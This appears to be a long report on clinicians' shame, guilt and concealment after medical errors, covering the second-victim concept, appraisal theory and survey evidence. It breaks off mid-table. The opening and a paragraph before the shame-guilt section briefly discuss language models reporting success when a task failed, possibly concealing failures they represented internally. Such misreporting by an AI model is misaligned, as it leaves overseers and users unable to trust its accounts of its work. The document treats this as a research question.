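# Shame, the second-victim experience and clinicians' self-image after medical errors

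## Errors, distress and the choice to tell

Doctors, nurses and other clinicians sometimes harm patients by mistake, and many are distressed afterwards. They may feel guilt, fear or shame, lose confidence in their judgment, and wonder whether they belong in the profession. People who work on patient safety have long assumed that these feelings also lead clinicians to hide their errors, which would keep hospitals from learning and patients from finding out what happened to them. The main question here is whether the feelings have that effect. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also fail at tasks, and their accounts of what they did sometimes omit the failure. A newer question is whether anything inside a model could affect its accounts in the way shame may affect a person's.

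Much of the medical discussion goes back to Wu's short BMJ editorial *Medical error* (2000), in which he recalled an incident from his hospital training. Another resident, a doctor still in training, missed the signs of pericardial tamponade on a patient's electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). In tamponade, fluid around the heart squeezes it and stops it from filling. The patient was rushed to the operating room late that night. The news spread, and the resident's peers went over the case repeatedly and concluded that the resident was incompetent. In an interview eleven years later, AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with…Albert Wu, MD, MPH* (2011), Wu added that the gossip lasted several days. The lack of sympathy dismayed him, and he privately wondered whether he could have made the same mistake. He called the resident the "second victim" of the error, a term that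 is now standard but disputed.

Wu does not say whether the patient lived. He also does not say that the resident tried to hide anything, and little could have been hidden because the whole peer group was talking about the case. Wu raises concealment a few paragraphs later, when he describes practitioners in general: "You question your competence but fear being discovered." He writes that they know they should confess but dread punishment and the patient's anger. The link between distress and secrecy is therefore Wu's generalisation from experience, and the famous case does not illustrate it.

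A better illustration comes from Danielle Ofri, a physician at Bellevue Hospital in New York. According to the American Medical Association's *How admitting mistakes may improve medicine* (2014), Ofri told a conference audience that as a trainee she had overlooked bleeding inside a patient's skull. The patient escaped harm, and Ofri "never told a soul" about the error, whereas everyone knew about the misread electrocardiogram.

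### Error, adverse event and near miss

A medical error occurs when a planned action in care does not go as intended, or when the plan itself was wrong. This definition comes from *To Err Is Human*, the 1999 US Institute of Medicine report that made medical error a public issue. *An Overview of To Err is Human* (2008) repeats the definition and notes that many errors injure nobody.

Its two halves describe different mistakes. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), published on a US federal agency's patient-safety website, illustrates the failed action with a nurse who brings a man his pills but hands them to the other patient in the room. Ofri's *Owning Up to Medical Error* describes a wrong plan she made at the start of her second year of residency. Her patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up dangerously in the blood. After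 an insulin drip brought his sugar back to normal, Ofri ordered the nurse to stop it. The nurse asked whether she wanted to give long-acting insulin first, and Ofri said no, reasoning that it might push his sugar too low. Her team did exactly what she had ordered, and the patient went back into ketoacidosis because he had not received the long-acting dose that prevents it.

An adverse event is harm caused by care rather than by the disease, whether or not anyone made an error. AHRQ PSNet gives an example of harm without error from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large review of hospital records. A patient had a stroke during angiography, an imaging test of the heart's arteries. The test probably caused the stroke, although the doctors had good reason to do it and did it properly, and the patient was not at high risk of a stroke. The misdirected pills, by contrast, were an error that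 caused no harm, because the roommate saw that they were not his, did not take them and alerted the nurse.

Some errors do harm patients. The same study describes a man with rectal bleeding whose physician examined only part of the bowel, found nothing and reassured him while the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread. Patient-safety writers call this a preventable adverse event. Most errors, however, cause no injury, according to the FSU College of Medicine's *Patient Safety Definitions*.

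A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone caught it in time. Definitions differ, though, on whether the error can reach the patient. The Betsy Lehman Center, the Massachusetts patient-safety agency, counts it as a near miss when a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin and has no reaction. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents* applied the World Health Organization's scheme to emergency care of children. Under that scheme, a near miss never reaches the patient, so the penicillin case would be a "no harm incident". Two surveys of near misses may therefore be counting different things.

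Ofri's insulin case shows that the line between a near miss and an adverse event can be unclear. She calls it a near miss because the patient recovered fully, but by her own account he spent an extra day in intensive care and needed urgent treatment to protect his heart. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, counts an unintended injury from care as harm if it requires additional monitoring, treatment or hospitalisation. By that definition, her patient probably suffered an adverse event. AHRQ PSNet reports that when two trained clinicians review the same chart independently, they usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event took place, and they may also disagree on whether it was preventable.

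Clinicians can feel distress after a patient is harmed whether or not the event is classified as an error. *Shame Competent Response to Medical Error* (Bynum, Thornton and Dolezal, 2025) discusses a case written to represent a typical situation. A young family doctor called DW places an intrauterine device, and the patient's uterus perforates and she needs emergency surgery. The case description includes no slip by DW, and perforation is a known risk even when the procedure is done carefully. DW still feels like a failure. He sleeps badly, snaps at a nurse, and sends the next patient who needs the device to a colleague. Studies of clinicians' distress tend to mix errors with adverse events of this kind, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

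### Whom a clinician can tell

After an error, a clinician may talk to a colleague, go to a supervisor, file a report in the hospital's incident system, or tell the patient or family. Wolf and Hughes, in *Error Reporting and Disclosure*, distinguish reporting from disclosure, and the usage here follows theirs closely. *Reporting* means telling the institution, through a supervisor or an incident system. *Disclosure* means telling the patient or family that an error happened, and neither term covers confiding in a colleague.

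A clinician can easily make one kind of disclosure and omit another. In the insulin case, Ofri panicked and immediately paged her supervisor, the senior resident, who berated her in the middle of the emergency room in front of her intern. Nobody seems to have told the patient. Ofri writes that today the team would go to him, explain the error and apologise, and that as a young doctor she could not have imagined anything more dreadful. DW's department already has the perforation on the agenda of its next morbidity and mortality conference, where doctors review cases that went badly, but he has not talked to any colleague about it because he fears that doing so would harm his reputation.

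Surveys that ask a single question about disclosure don't separate telling a patient from telling a colleague. In *North-African doctors as second victims of medical errors*, Ben Saida, Grira and colleagues (2022) surveyed doctors at two Tunisian university hospitals. Of the 268 who said they had made an error, 87.7 percent said they had disclosed it and 68 percent had found support in talking to peers, but only 27 (10.1 percent) had told the patient and asked for forgiveness. That last figure may leave out doctors who told the patient without asking for forgiveness, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Most of the reported disclosure must have been to other doctors.

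Disclosure to the patient can also be partial. AHRQ PSNet's *Disclosure of Errors* (2019) describes full disclosure as including an explanation of why the error occurred and how the team will limit its effects and prevent another, an acknowledgement of responsibility, and an apology. Most physicians agree with this in principle, but many choose their words carefully and never clearly explain the error or its effect on the patient's health. A doctor who says "I'm so sorry this happened" may honestly report having disclosed the error, while the patient may leave without learning that anyone made a mistake.

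### Concealment and other reasons for silence

Concealment here means knowingly keeping an error from someone entitled to hear about it. Simply failing to tell them is *nondisclosure*, which may happen because the clinician does not notice the error, is unsure whether something they noticed counts as one, or intends to report it but never does.

Mundane causes seem to account for much underreporting. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, used a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Investigators identified the patients whom care had harmed, looked for those events in the hospitals' incident systems, and estimated that the systems had captured 14 percent. According to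 hospital administrators, staff had not perceived 61 percent of all the events as reportable, and the remaining 25 percent were of a kind that staff commonly report but had not reported this time.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up on patients discharged in October 2018, found some improvement, but hospitals had still missed half of the harm events. The explanation was much the same as before, with hospitals often defining harm narrowly. In 46 percent of the missed events, staff had not regarded the event as harm, and in 18 percent it was not standard practice to record that sort of event, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

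These numbers do not rule out concealment. They cover harmful events, many of which involved no error, and the explanations came from hospitals, which may not know why a particular nurse or surgeon kept quiet. Staff may have forgotten to report the 25 percent that they would normally have reported, been too overworked to do so, or hidden them deliberately, in any proportion. Someone hiding an event might also say, "I didn't think it was reportable." Still, a low reporting rate does not by itself show that shame kept staff from reporting.

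Some nurses are unsure what the terms mean. In *Exploring the knowledge gaps and reporting procedures for adverse events*, an interview study with nurses in Limpopo, South Africa, a specialist nurse and a nurse manager both described a near miss as a type of adverse event. That confusion should, if anything, lead to more reports. But a nurse who thinks that only injuries count would not report an error that caused no injury, even with no wish to hide it. Custom also affects reporting. Wolf and Hughes found in their review of the research that physicians can recognise errors as well as nurses can, but nurses are more likely to enter them into a reporting system.

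### The common belief as a chain

The belief that shame leads clinicians to conceal errors is old and still current. *An Overview of To Err is Human* lists "personal feelings of shame" among the reasons professionals have had difficulty admitting errors, along with fear of censure, blame and lawsuits. Wolf and Hughes write that clinicians are typically so devastated and embarrassed by their mistakes that they may try to conceal them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shame in healthcare*, a summary of an essay in The Lancet by Dolezal and Bynum, says that clinicians avoid shame by withholding errors and near misses. Ofri makes the fullest argument, drawing on an error of her own that humiliated her and after which she stopped seeing herself as a competent, even excellent, doctor. She concludes that any disclosure policy that ignores shame will fail because of a "gut instinct to hide".

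Set out step by step, the belief is a causal chain:

1. An error causes distress.
2. The distress includes shame, a painful judgment that the whole self is flawed.
3. Shame threatens the clinician's self-image: how good and competent they take themselves to be, and wish others to think them.
4. The threat causes the clinician to hide the error.

There is little doubt that errors cause distress. AHRQ PSNet's *Second Victims* (2019) cites a survey of more than 3,000 American and Canadian physicians in which 81 percent reported some job-related stress from an error or near miss. The later steps are less certain. The distress might be mostly guilt over the particular act, or fear, and a doctor who keeps quiet on a lawyer's advice may feel no shame. It is also unclear whether shame damages self-image or follows from that damage. Ofri uses the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare's definition of shame as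 a reaction to failing to live up to one's image of oneself, which puts the damage to self-image first.

The argument depends most on the step from threat to hiding. The word "hide" makes this step look easier than it is, because people can hide themselves without hiding an error. Bynum and colleagues describe hiding as one of several ways in which ashamed people protect themselves, along with disengagement, defensiveness and attacks on others. DW withdraws from his colleagues while the perforation is on the conference agenda. Ofri wanted to crawl under a rock, but she had already called for help. Although both were deeply ashamed, neither concealed the event from the institution.

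Some evidence suggests that shame can keep clinicians silent even when they have little reason to fear punishment. In the 2011 interview, Wu recalled asking interns and residents to describe their worst mistake in an anonymous survey. One of them apologised to him because she had wanted to fill it in but could not. An anonymous form carries little risk of a lawsuit or a reprimand, so fear of punishment explains her silence poorly. However, this is a single recollection, and she did let Wu know that she had something to tell.

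Silence could also cause shame, because keeping a secret is distressing. Wu describes clinicians who have not told the family about an error and wonder whether the family knows. A serious error might also produce both more shame and more legal danger, and the legal danger could keep ashamed clinicians quiet even if shame had no effect on what they said. A survey that finds shame and silence in the same people cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

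The same chain can be applied to language models, if the terms are used carefully. Developers train a model to play a persona, usually a helpful assistant, and a model playing that persona may report that a task succeeded when it failed. Here too, the report may be false because nothing in the model registered the failure. Concealment would require the model to have represented the failure internally and left it out of the report. For anything like shame, the failure would also have to trigger a state that bears on how the model represents itself, and that state would have to cause the omission. Researchers can look for such a state and test its effects without settling whether the model feels anything.

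## Shame and guilt

People who believe that shame leads clinicians to hide errors usually also believe that guilt leads people to admit them and make amends. If both beliefs are true, it matters which emotion a doctor feels after ordering the wrong drug, and a survey that measures only "distress" is of limited use because it doesn't distinguish between them. Psychologists have a detailed theory of how shame and guilt arise, but they agree less about what people do once they feel them.

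### What each emotion judges

Shame is a judgment of the whole self, whereas guilt is a painful judgment that one did a particular wrong thing. Embarrassment is a response to a slip in front of a real or imagined audience. Humiliation is a response to degrading treatment by someone else.

One error can produce guilt, embarrassment, humiliation and shame. In the insulin case, Ofri felt guilty about a specific order. Being unable to explain it in front of her intern would embarrass most people, and the senior resident's shouting humiliated her. The shame was about her whole picture of herself as a doctor, and it was harder to bear. *Shame, Guilt, and Medical Error in Ann Patchett's State of Wonder* (Dolezal and Rose, 2022) quotes her as calling the guilt "the easy part".

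Humiliation is the hardest of the four to place. Tracy and Robins (2004), in *Putting the Self Into Self-Conscious Emotions*, suggest that it is close to shame but focused on how one appears to others, and they note that some writers think it always requires someone who does the humiliating. *Shame*, an article about a medical-school class that went wrong, instead groups humiliation with guilt as something temporary and local. As this report uses the terms, a person can feel humiliated without feeling ashamed, which is common in hospitals. A trainee whose supervisor shouts at her may feel humiliated, but she becomes ashamed only if she accepts the supervisor's judgment of her.

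When researchers asked people to describe real episodes of shame and guilt, both emotions occurred in public and in private, although shame was more common in front of others. This contradicts an older view that shame is public and guilt private. A doctor can therefore be ashamed of an error that nobody else has noticed, which is also when the error is easiest to hide.

People do not always label shame and guilt correctly. Dolezal and Rose discuss a novel about Marina, a trainee obstetrician who starts an emergency caesarean after her supervisor has told her to wait, and blinds the baby in one eye. She tells the parents about the error and apologises, they accept the apology, and the hospital clears her. She still gives up clinical medicine and cuts off everyone who knows what happened. Marina calls her feeling guilt, but Dolezal and Rose think it is shame, because an accepted apology should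 have eased guilt. They draw on the psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis, who held that people often suppress intense shame and talk about guilt instead. A novel is not evidence about doctors, and a theory that can treat any professed guilt as suppressed shame is hard to refute. But the possibility matters when reading surveys, since a clinician who ticks "guilt" may mean either feeling.

### How a failure becomes shame or guilt

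Tracy and Robins offer an appraisal theory, in which the emotion a person feels depends on how they interpret an event. They describe this interpretation as a series of questions, but add that people probably work through several at once, partly without being aware of it.

William Bynum, the family doctor behind much of the research on shame in medicine, badly tore a patient's vagina when he was a resident delivering her baby with a vacuum device. In *To Pull Back the Curtain on Shame in Medical Education*, published in *Academic Medicine*, he describes slipping out of the room afterward and hiding on the floor behind a chair.

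People feel shame or guilt only when their attention turns to themselves. A doctor absorbed in stopping a haemorrhage may feel only fear. As evidence, Tracy and Robins cite a study of patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients behaved inappropriately but weren't embarrassed until they watched themselves on video.

The event must then matter to the person's identity, which includes who they think they are, who they hope to be and who they think they should be. It must also conflict with that identity. Injuring a patient conflicts with being a good doctor, whereas a difficult delivery that went well would fit that identity and might produce pride.

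The person next judges what caused the event. A student who blames a failed exam on an unfair examiner will probably be angry. To feel shame or guilt, the student has to attribute the failure to something internal. Tracy and Robins define "internal" very broadly, as anything about the person that caused the event, even if they neither intended the event nor could have prevented it. Their example is someone who feels embarrassed after another person spills soup on them.

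When people blame an internal cause, they feel shame if the cause is stable and global ("I'm a dumb person") and guilt if it is specific and changeable ("I didn't try hard enough"). If Bynum had blamed the tear on how he handled the device that one time, the theory would predict guilt. Instead, behind the chair, he saw himself as broken and incompetent, and by his own account in Maastricht University's *Out of the shadows*, he couldn't think of himself in any other way for days.

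Stability and globality usually occur together, but not always. A surgeon may decide that she will never be good at one operation but is otherwise competent. That cause is stable but specific, and the theory does not clearly predict which emotion will follow. Much professional self-criticism probably takes this form.

The evidence supports the theory better for shame than for guilt. In one experiment that Tracy and Robins describe, participants read about an imagined wrong. Some completed the thought "if only" by changing what kind of person they were, such as by being a better friend, and others by changing what they had done. The first group reported more shame and less guilt. Other studies found that people who blame a poor performance on lack of ability tend to feel shame, and people who blame it on lack of effort tend to feel guilt. But when researchers compared how people habitually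 explain events, they found the expected link between global self-blame and shame, and none between specific self-blame and guilt.

Tracy and Robins later ran four studies, reported in *Appraisal Antecedents of Shame and Guilt*, and the results broadly fitted the theory. They also found that people who habitually blame outside causes are more prone to shame. One explanation for this unexpected result is that people blame others to escape shame, so a doctor who immediately faults the nurse may be more ashamed than he appears. *Examining the relationship of person factors and attributions with body-related shame*, a study of how people feel about their bodies, supported the theory only in part. Blaming global causes predicted shame, which fits the theory. But blaming stable causes and blaming global causes both predicted guilt, which the theory links to unstable, specific causes.

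### Do ashamed people hide?

The theory's standard prediction is that people who attribute a failure to a permanent defect in themselves will hide, because they see nothing they can fix, while those who attribute it to a particular act will apologise and try to put it right. *Shame, guilt and the medical learner*, by Bynum and the psychologist Jeffrey Goodie, brought this contrast into medical education, but it took most of its evidence on shame's harmful effects from general psychology and then looked for matching patterns among doctors.

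That general evidence has become more complicated since the mid-2000s. In experiments published in 2010, the Dutch psychologists de Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 214 students to imagine giving a class presentation that went either disastrously or normally. The students could then volunteer to present again. Of those who had imagined the disaster, 41 percent volunteered, against 18 percent of the others, which is the opposite of what would be expected if shame makes people hide. Students tended to volunteer if they wanted to restore a good view of themselves, and to decline if they wanted to protect themselves from further damage.

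This result is a little less striking than it sounds, because a student whose talk went fine has little reason to give another, and 59 percent of the ashamed students still said no. A second study avoided the first of these problems. Sixty-five students wrote about either a real experience of shame or an ordinary weekday, then rated how willing they would be to take unrelated tests of ability. The ashamed group was still more willing, averaging 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10 compared with 5.0 for the others, but the difference was modest and the choice was imagined.

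De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2011), in *A functionalist account of shame-induced behaviour*, found that the wish to restore the self weakened when doing so was risky or difficult, while the wish to protect it from more harm did not change. On their account, ashamed people first try to recover their standing and withdraw if that seems too risky or difficult.

In earlier laboratory work, the group had made some students believe they had failed an intelligence test. After the test, each student's computer displayed false scores for the whole group. Some students saw that they had scored 9 out of 20, labelled insufficient, while everyone else had scored between 16 and 19. The students then played a game in which they could keep ten coins or give some to a partner, for whom each coin was worth twice as much. Among students who were usually selfish in such games, those who had been shamed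 gave an average of 5.4 coins to a partner who had seen their score, compared with 3.6 from those who had not received the bad result. The shamed students gave no more than usual to a partner who did not know their score. Students who were usually generous showed no increase in either case, and the statistical support for the overall pattern was borderline.

A later pair of experiments tested withdrawal more directly by letting people choose between doing a task alone and doing one with someone else. In the first, 62 percent of students who had just recalled something shameful chose company, against 42 percent of a comparison group and 25 percent of those who had recalled something they felt guilty about. This is roughly the reverse of the standard prediction. However, only the shared task involved money. The second experiment removed that difference, and ashamed students still preferred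 company, whether or not the other person knew about their failure.

None of these students had the chance to conceal anything. In the laboratory, the computer had already shown everyone the bad score, and in the other studies nobody asked the students whether they would confess. This seriously limits what the experiments can show about medical errors, because a doctor can try to restore her image without telling the truth. A doctor ashamed of an insulin error could read about insulin, volunteer for the next difficult patient and tell nobody. Hiding the error might even be part of restoring her image if she wants to regain her colleagues' good opinion. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that ashamed people simply withdraw, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they keep secrets.

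The broadest evidence comes from *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (Leach and Cidam, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 90 published samples with 12,364 people. The outcome was "constructive approach", meaning helpful behaviour towards others or efforts to improve oneself. Leach and Cidam expected shame's effect to depend on whether the failure could be repaired. They report effects as *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. A negative *g* means that more shame went with less constructive behaviour.

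| | More repairable failure | Less repairable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (main analysis, 90 samples) | 0.47 | −0.34 |
| Shame (comparison with guilt, 42 samples) | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Guilt (same comparison) | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Shame and guilt were practically indistinguishable when people could repair the failure. When they could not, guilt was still associated with some constructive behaviour, but shame was not. The old contrast therefore holds only for failures that seem beyond repair. Even there, it is uncertain how harmful shame is, because the main analysis gives a clear negative effect while the smaller comparison gives one close to zero. Leach and Cidam also found a positive effect of 0.37 where people could repair their social image, although the estimate was imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.68). Because the samples all came from published work, the figures may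 be somewhat inflated if researchers did not publish weak results.

It is not obvious what counts as repairable after a medical error. Ofri's patient recovered, so in one sense she repaired the failure within a day, yet she doubted for weeks whether she was any good. A doctor whose patient has died cannot undo the death but can still tell the family the truth and help to change the procedure that failed. Whether that feels like repair will depend partly on how the hospital responds. If admitting the error brings a public reprimand, it will look like more damage, and on de Hooge's account that is when ashamed people protect themselves. If this is right, the hospital's response would determine much of what ashamed clinicians do, and it would be a mistake to blame shame alone.

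### Interviews with trainees

The students in these experiments imagined bad presentations or read false test scores. Bynum's interview studies are closer to medicine. For *Sentinel Emotional Events*, Bynum, Artino and colleagues (2019) interviewed 12 volunteers, all internal medicine residents at a large American teaching hospital. Before the interview, each resident wrote about a time during training when they had felt "flawed, deficient, or unworthy".

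An ICE Blog summary of the study lists medical errors among the triggers of residents' shame, along with harsh treatment by a supervisor and failure to win an academic post. Some reactions were fleeting and others debilitating. Residents described isolation, disengagement from learning, reduced empathy and unprofessional behaviour. They also described learning more, becoming more willing to ask for help and getting on better with other people. The greater willingness to ask for help and the better relationships are hard to reconcile with the view that shame always makes people withdraw from others.

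Bynum, Teunissen and Varpio (2021), in *In the Shadow of Shame*, did something similar with 16 students at a private American medical school, half of whom had finished only their preclinical year. Each session lasted two hours and began with a definition of shame and half an hour of writing. One participant had failed an anatomy exam and sat the retake with eight classmates. The student thought none of the others were failures or frauds, only people who needed more time, but could not see themselves the same way. This illustrates the appraisal theory, because everyone in the room had failed the same exam, but the student explained their own failure differently from the others'.

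This study also contains the most direct support for the common belief. Participants "hid their failures and mistakes", lied about their struggles and studied in secret. But Bynum and colleagues do not say how many did so, or whether any of the mistakes affected a patient. Bynum, Varpio and colleagues (2021) report in a companion paper on the origins of the students' shame, *'I'm unworthy of being in this space'*, that much of it came from low marks and mistreatment. Studying in secret is a form of concealment, but it does not withhold anything that a patient is owed. Shame can also damage care without secrecy. One student, ignored by a resident whose approval she badly wanted, worked so hard to win the resident's attention that she lost sight of the patient.

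Interviews like these show that some trainees feel shame after errors, that it can be severe, and that it can go with secrecy but can also lead someone to ask for help. They cannot show how often any of this happens. Every participant had agreed to talk about shame, and the interview guide in Bynum and colleagues' 2019 study asked residents why they had felt deficient or flawed, so the study left out residents who felt only guilt after a serious error. The most secretive people may never have volunteered. The interviews also cannot separate the effects of shame from those of other circumstances, such as a bullying supervisor, who might cause both shame and silence. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not generalise statistically, that participants may have dwelt on their worst experiences or held some back, and that the 2021 analysis left out how students recovered.

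*Residents' responses to medical error* (2006) reports interviews with 26 randomly selected residents from one teaching hospital. These residents also described intense emotional reactions to errors, which were stronger when the patient did badly and when they felt more responsible. This is some evidence that the intensity is not simply a product of who volunteers, although strong emotion and felt responsibility are as compatible with guilt as with shame.

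The good effects are less certain. *Shame in medical clerkship*, another study of students in clinical training, found none. The shame there came mostly from clinicians humiliating or dismissing students, which a student cannot repair by studying harder, so the difference fits Leach and Cidam's results reasonably well. It also fits *How Medical Learners Engage with Shame*, in which Kulawiec, Dolezal and Bynum re-analysed 14 of the 28 transcripts from Bynum's interviews. They found that trainees in supportive surroundings more often managed to separate the shame from their sense of who they were, while isolating pressure tended to deepen it. They had picked those transcripts for variety, so the contrast is only a hypothesis about what helps. Bynum's later work on professional identity examines how trainees interpret such episodes in the longer run.

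### Harm without fault

The distinction between shame and guilt rests on the assumption that the person has done something wrong or is in some way defective. Some clinicians who harm patients have done nothing wrong and are not defective. DW, the young family doctor whose patient's uterus perforated when he placed an intrauterine device, may be one of them. If a review found that he had warned the patient of the risk and followed every step correctly, it would be unclear what he should feel.

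The appraisal theory easily explains why he blames himself, since it requires only that the harm came from something about him, and his hand was on the instrument. But his guilt would rest on the false belief that he should have done some particular thing differently. Shame would be even further from the truth, because he would be treating one carefully performed procedure as proof that he is defective. He sends his next patient to a colleague, which makes sense only if he holds some such belief, because if his technique was sound, she faces no more risk from him than from the colleague.

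It would still be strange for him to feel nothing, or only what a nurse down the corridor feels on hearing the news. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this kind of case in his essay *Moral Luck*, using the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any onlooker will regret the death, but the driver will also feel what Williams called *agent-regret*. A person can feel this regret only about what they themselves did, even unintentionally, and it often brings a wish to make amends. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, yet we would think worse of him if he agreed too quickly and was untroubled.

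Agent-regret differs from guilt because it involves no verdict on DW. One may still object that if he and his colleague are equally careful and only DW's patient suffers a perforation, bad luck should not give him a burden that the colleague escapes. The best answer is that DW is the person through whom this patient came to harm, which gives him a role the colleague does not have. The patient will probably want to hear from him what happened. Our discomfort with the untroubled driver does not prove that he is making a mistake, since we may just find a show of concern reassuring. But agent-regret, unlike guilt or shame, at least does not require DW to believe anything false. Questionnaires rarely include it as an option, so some of the "guilt" that clinicians report after adverse events may be agent-regret.

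The difference between shame and guilt affects what clinicians should say after an error. The ethicist Daniel Tigard has argued for keeping individual responsibility after errors because, as AHRQ PSNet's *Taking the blame* summarises, a healthy acceptance of responsibility makes disclosure and apology possible. In *But it's not my fault* (2019), he extends the advice to clinicians who may not be to blame, warning them against saying "it's not my fault" even when it is true. He does not want injured patients left with only "the system" to hold responsible. A reply, *Blame and its consequences for healthcare professionals*, accepts that clinicians should express regret and apologise sincerely, but argues that urging them to take the blame does more harm than good.

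The critics have the stronger argument in DW's case, because taking the blame would mean telling the patient something untrue. Tigard is still right that "it's not my fault" is a poor thing to say to someone who has just had emergency surgery. DW can express agent-regret by going to her, explaining that the device he placed went through the wall of her uterus, and saying that he is sorry. In the first hours he may not know whether he made a mistake, and he can tell her so. Once the review has cleared him, "I'm so sorry this happened", with an explanation of how it happened, is a complete and honest account, though it would leave out the error if a careless doctor said it.

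## The second victim

DW's patient suffered a perforation that may have been nobody's fault, so whether DW counts as a "second victim" depends on the definition. Wu introduced the term in 2000 in writing about doctors wounded by their own mistakes, which would exclude DW. He added that nurses, pharmacists and other staff also make errors and "often bear silent witness to mistakes", and he called them victims too, but he gave no formal definition.

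*The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider "second victim"* (Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues, 2009) defines a second victim as a healthcare provider who was involved in an unanticipated adverse event, a medical error or a patient injury, and was traumatised by it. DW could qualify, because this definition does not require an error. It is less clear whether a nurse who only watched would qualify, since Scott and colleagues do not say what counts as involvement.

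Vanhaecht, Seys and colleagues (2022) defined the term in *An Evidence and Consensus-Based Definition of Second Victim*. Working for a European research network, they reviewed 83 publications and revised a draft over several meetings. Their definition covers any healthcare worker "directly or indirectly involved" in an unanticipated adverse event, an unintentional error or a patient injury, who is "also negatively impacted". They chose "worker" to include cleaners and students. "Indirectly" includes colleagues on the same ward and managers who feel responsible for the conditions that led to the event. They dropped "traumatized" because trauma is a diagnosis, and added "also" to acknowledge that the patient and family suffered first.

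The new wording sets no minimum for the negative impact, so one bad night might be enough. An earlier draft excluded anyone "reckless or malicious", and Vanhaecht and colleagues say that the final version still does, but the only sign of this is the word "unintentional" before "healthcare error". Reckless surgeons seldom intend their errors, so they could still qualify, either under that phrase or under "patient injury". Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Second victim*, object that the definition overlooks students and support staff. This seems mistaken, because Vanhaecht and colleagues name both groups when they explain their wording.

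A broad definition of "second victim" suits a hospital deciding whom to help, but it is less useful for studying concealment, because a witness has no error of their own to hide. In *The second victim phenomenon in Japan* (Aikawa, Tomooka and colleagues, 2026), 884 healthcare workers described an incident they remembered. Of these, 250 had only observed the incident, and 245 described harm that involved no error.

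### Six stages and three endings

Scott and colleagues also produced the best-known account of what happens to second victims over time. They recruited staff whose cases the University of Missouri's health system had investigated between 2003 and 2007, and interviewed 31 of the 43 people they approached: ten physicians, eleven nurses and ten others, such as respiratory therapists and social workers. The events had taken place between three weeks and 44 months earlier. From the transcripts they derived six stages:

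1. **Chaos and accident response.** The clinician realises what has happened and tries to stabilise the patient, often while too distracted to think clearly. Some hand over to a colleague.
2. **Intrusive reflections.** They replay the event, ask "what if", feel inadequate and withdraw from other people.
3. **Restoring personal integrity.** They look for acceptance from someone they trust and worry about whether colleagues will trust them again. Gossip can hold them at this point.
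4. **Enduring the inquisition.** The institution starts asking questions. They repeat their account to various people, learn how the hospital will inform the family, and fear for their job or licence.
5. **Obtaining emotional first aid.** They seek support, but many are unsure who is safe to talk to or what the privacy laws allow them to say.
6. **Moving on.** They drop out, survive or thrive.

The first three stages can overlap. *Dropping out* means changing role, moving to another unit or leaving the profession. Someone who is *surviving* performs adequately but still has intrusive thoughts; one participant could admit the mistake but had not worked out how to forgive themselves. *Thriving* means making something good come of the event. For example, an ambulance worker who had struggled to get a blood pressure reading went back to the vehicle before the end of the shift and took a test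 ride to find out why.

Scott and colleagues do not report how many people reached each ending, but a survey by Aikawa and colleagues gives rough figures for similar categories. Of their respondents, 57.1 percent said they had overcome the event and used it to improve, 30.8 percent had carried on working without symptoms, 7.8 percent had carried on with symptoms, and 4.3 percent had left their job. However, the survey recruited through professional bodies' mailing lists, and people who had left healthcare altogether were probably less likely to be on them.

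Other researchers have found similar sequences. *Experiences and responses of second victims of patient safety incidents in Korea* divides the accounts of 16 clinicians into five stages and describes them as broadly similar to Scott's. In *Second victim syndrome in surgeons*, Bryan, Ketley and colleagues (2026) describe a shorter sequence that Luu and colleagues drew from interviews with surgeons. It begins with a "kick", the bodily shock of the event, and continues with a "fall" into rumination and worry about reputation, a recovery, and a long-term impact that accumulates over a career.

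This agreement is weaker support than it appears. In all three studies, people recounted a painful event afterwards, and such stories tend to have a shock, a low point and some kind of resolution, whatever order the feelings came in. Scott and colleagues call the course of recovery "largely predictable", a strong claim to base on single interviews with 31 people. To test it, researchers would have to follow clinicians from the event onwards and count how many skip a stage or return to an earlier one.

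Scott and colleagues found their participants through the hospital's investigations, so a clinician who had successfully hidden an error could hardly have entered the sample. Such a person would face no inquisition and might never ask for emotional first aid, since asking would mean explaining why. The six stages therefore describe people whose events had already come to light.

### How common the symptoms are

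Two meta-analyses give the broadest figures. One, from 2020, pooled 18 studies of 11,649 healthcare providers who had been through an adverse event. The other, by Bryan and colleagues, drew on 36 papers about surgeons, but only some of them covered each symptom. The table shows the pooled percentage of clinicians reporting each reaction, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Reaction | 2020 meta-analysis, all professions | Bryan and colleagues, surgeons |
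|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 76 (33–95) | 56.3 (45.8–66.3) |
| Guilt | 51 (41–62) | 53.8 (41.3–65.8) |
| Regret or remorse | 72 (62–81) | no pooled figure |
| Troubling memories (2020); rumination (surgeons) | 81 (46–95) | 54.5 (32.9–74.2) |
| Anger at oneself (2020); any anger (surgeons) | 75 (59–86) | 17.2 (10.4–27.1) |
| Embarrassment (2020); shame or embarrassment (surgeons) | 52 (31–72) | 30.7 (17.8–48.2) |
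| Disturbed sleep | 35 (22–51) | 50.5 (38.4–62.5) |

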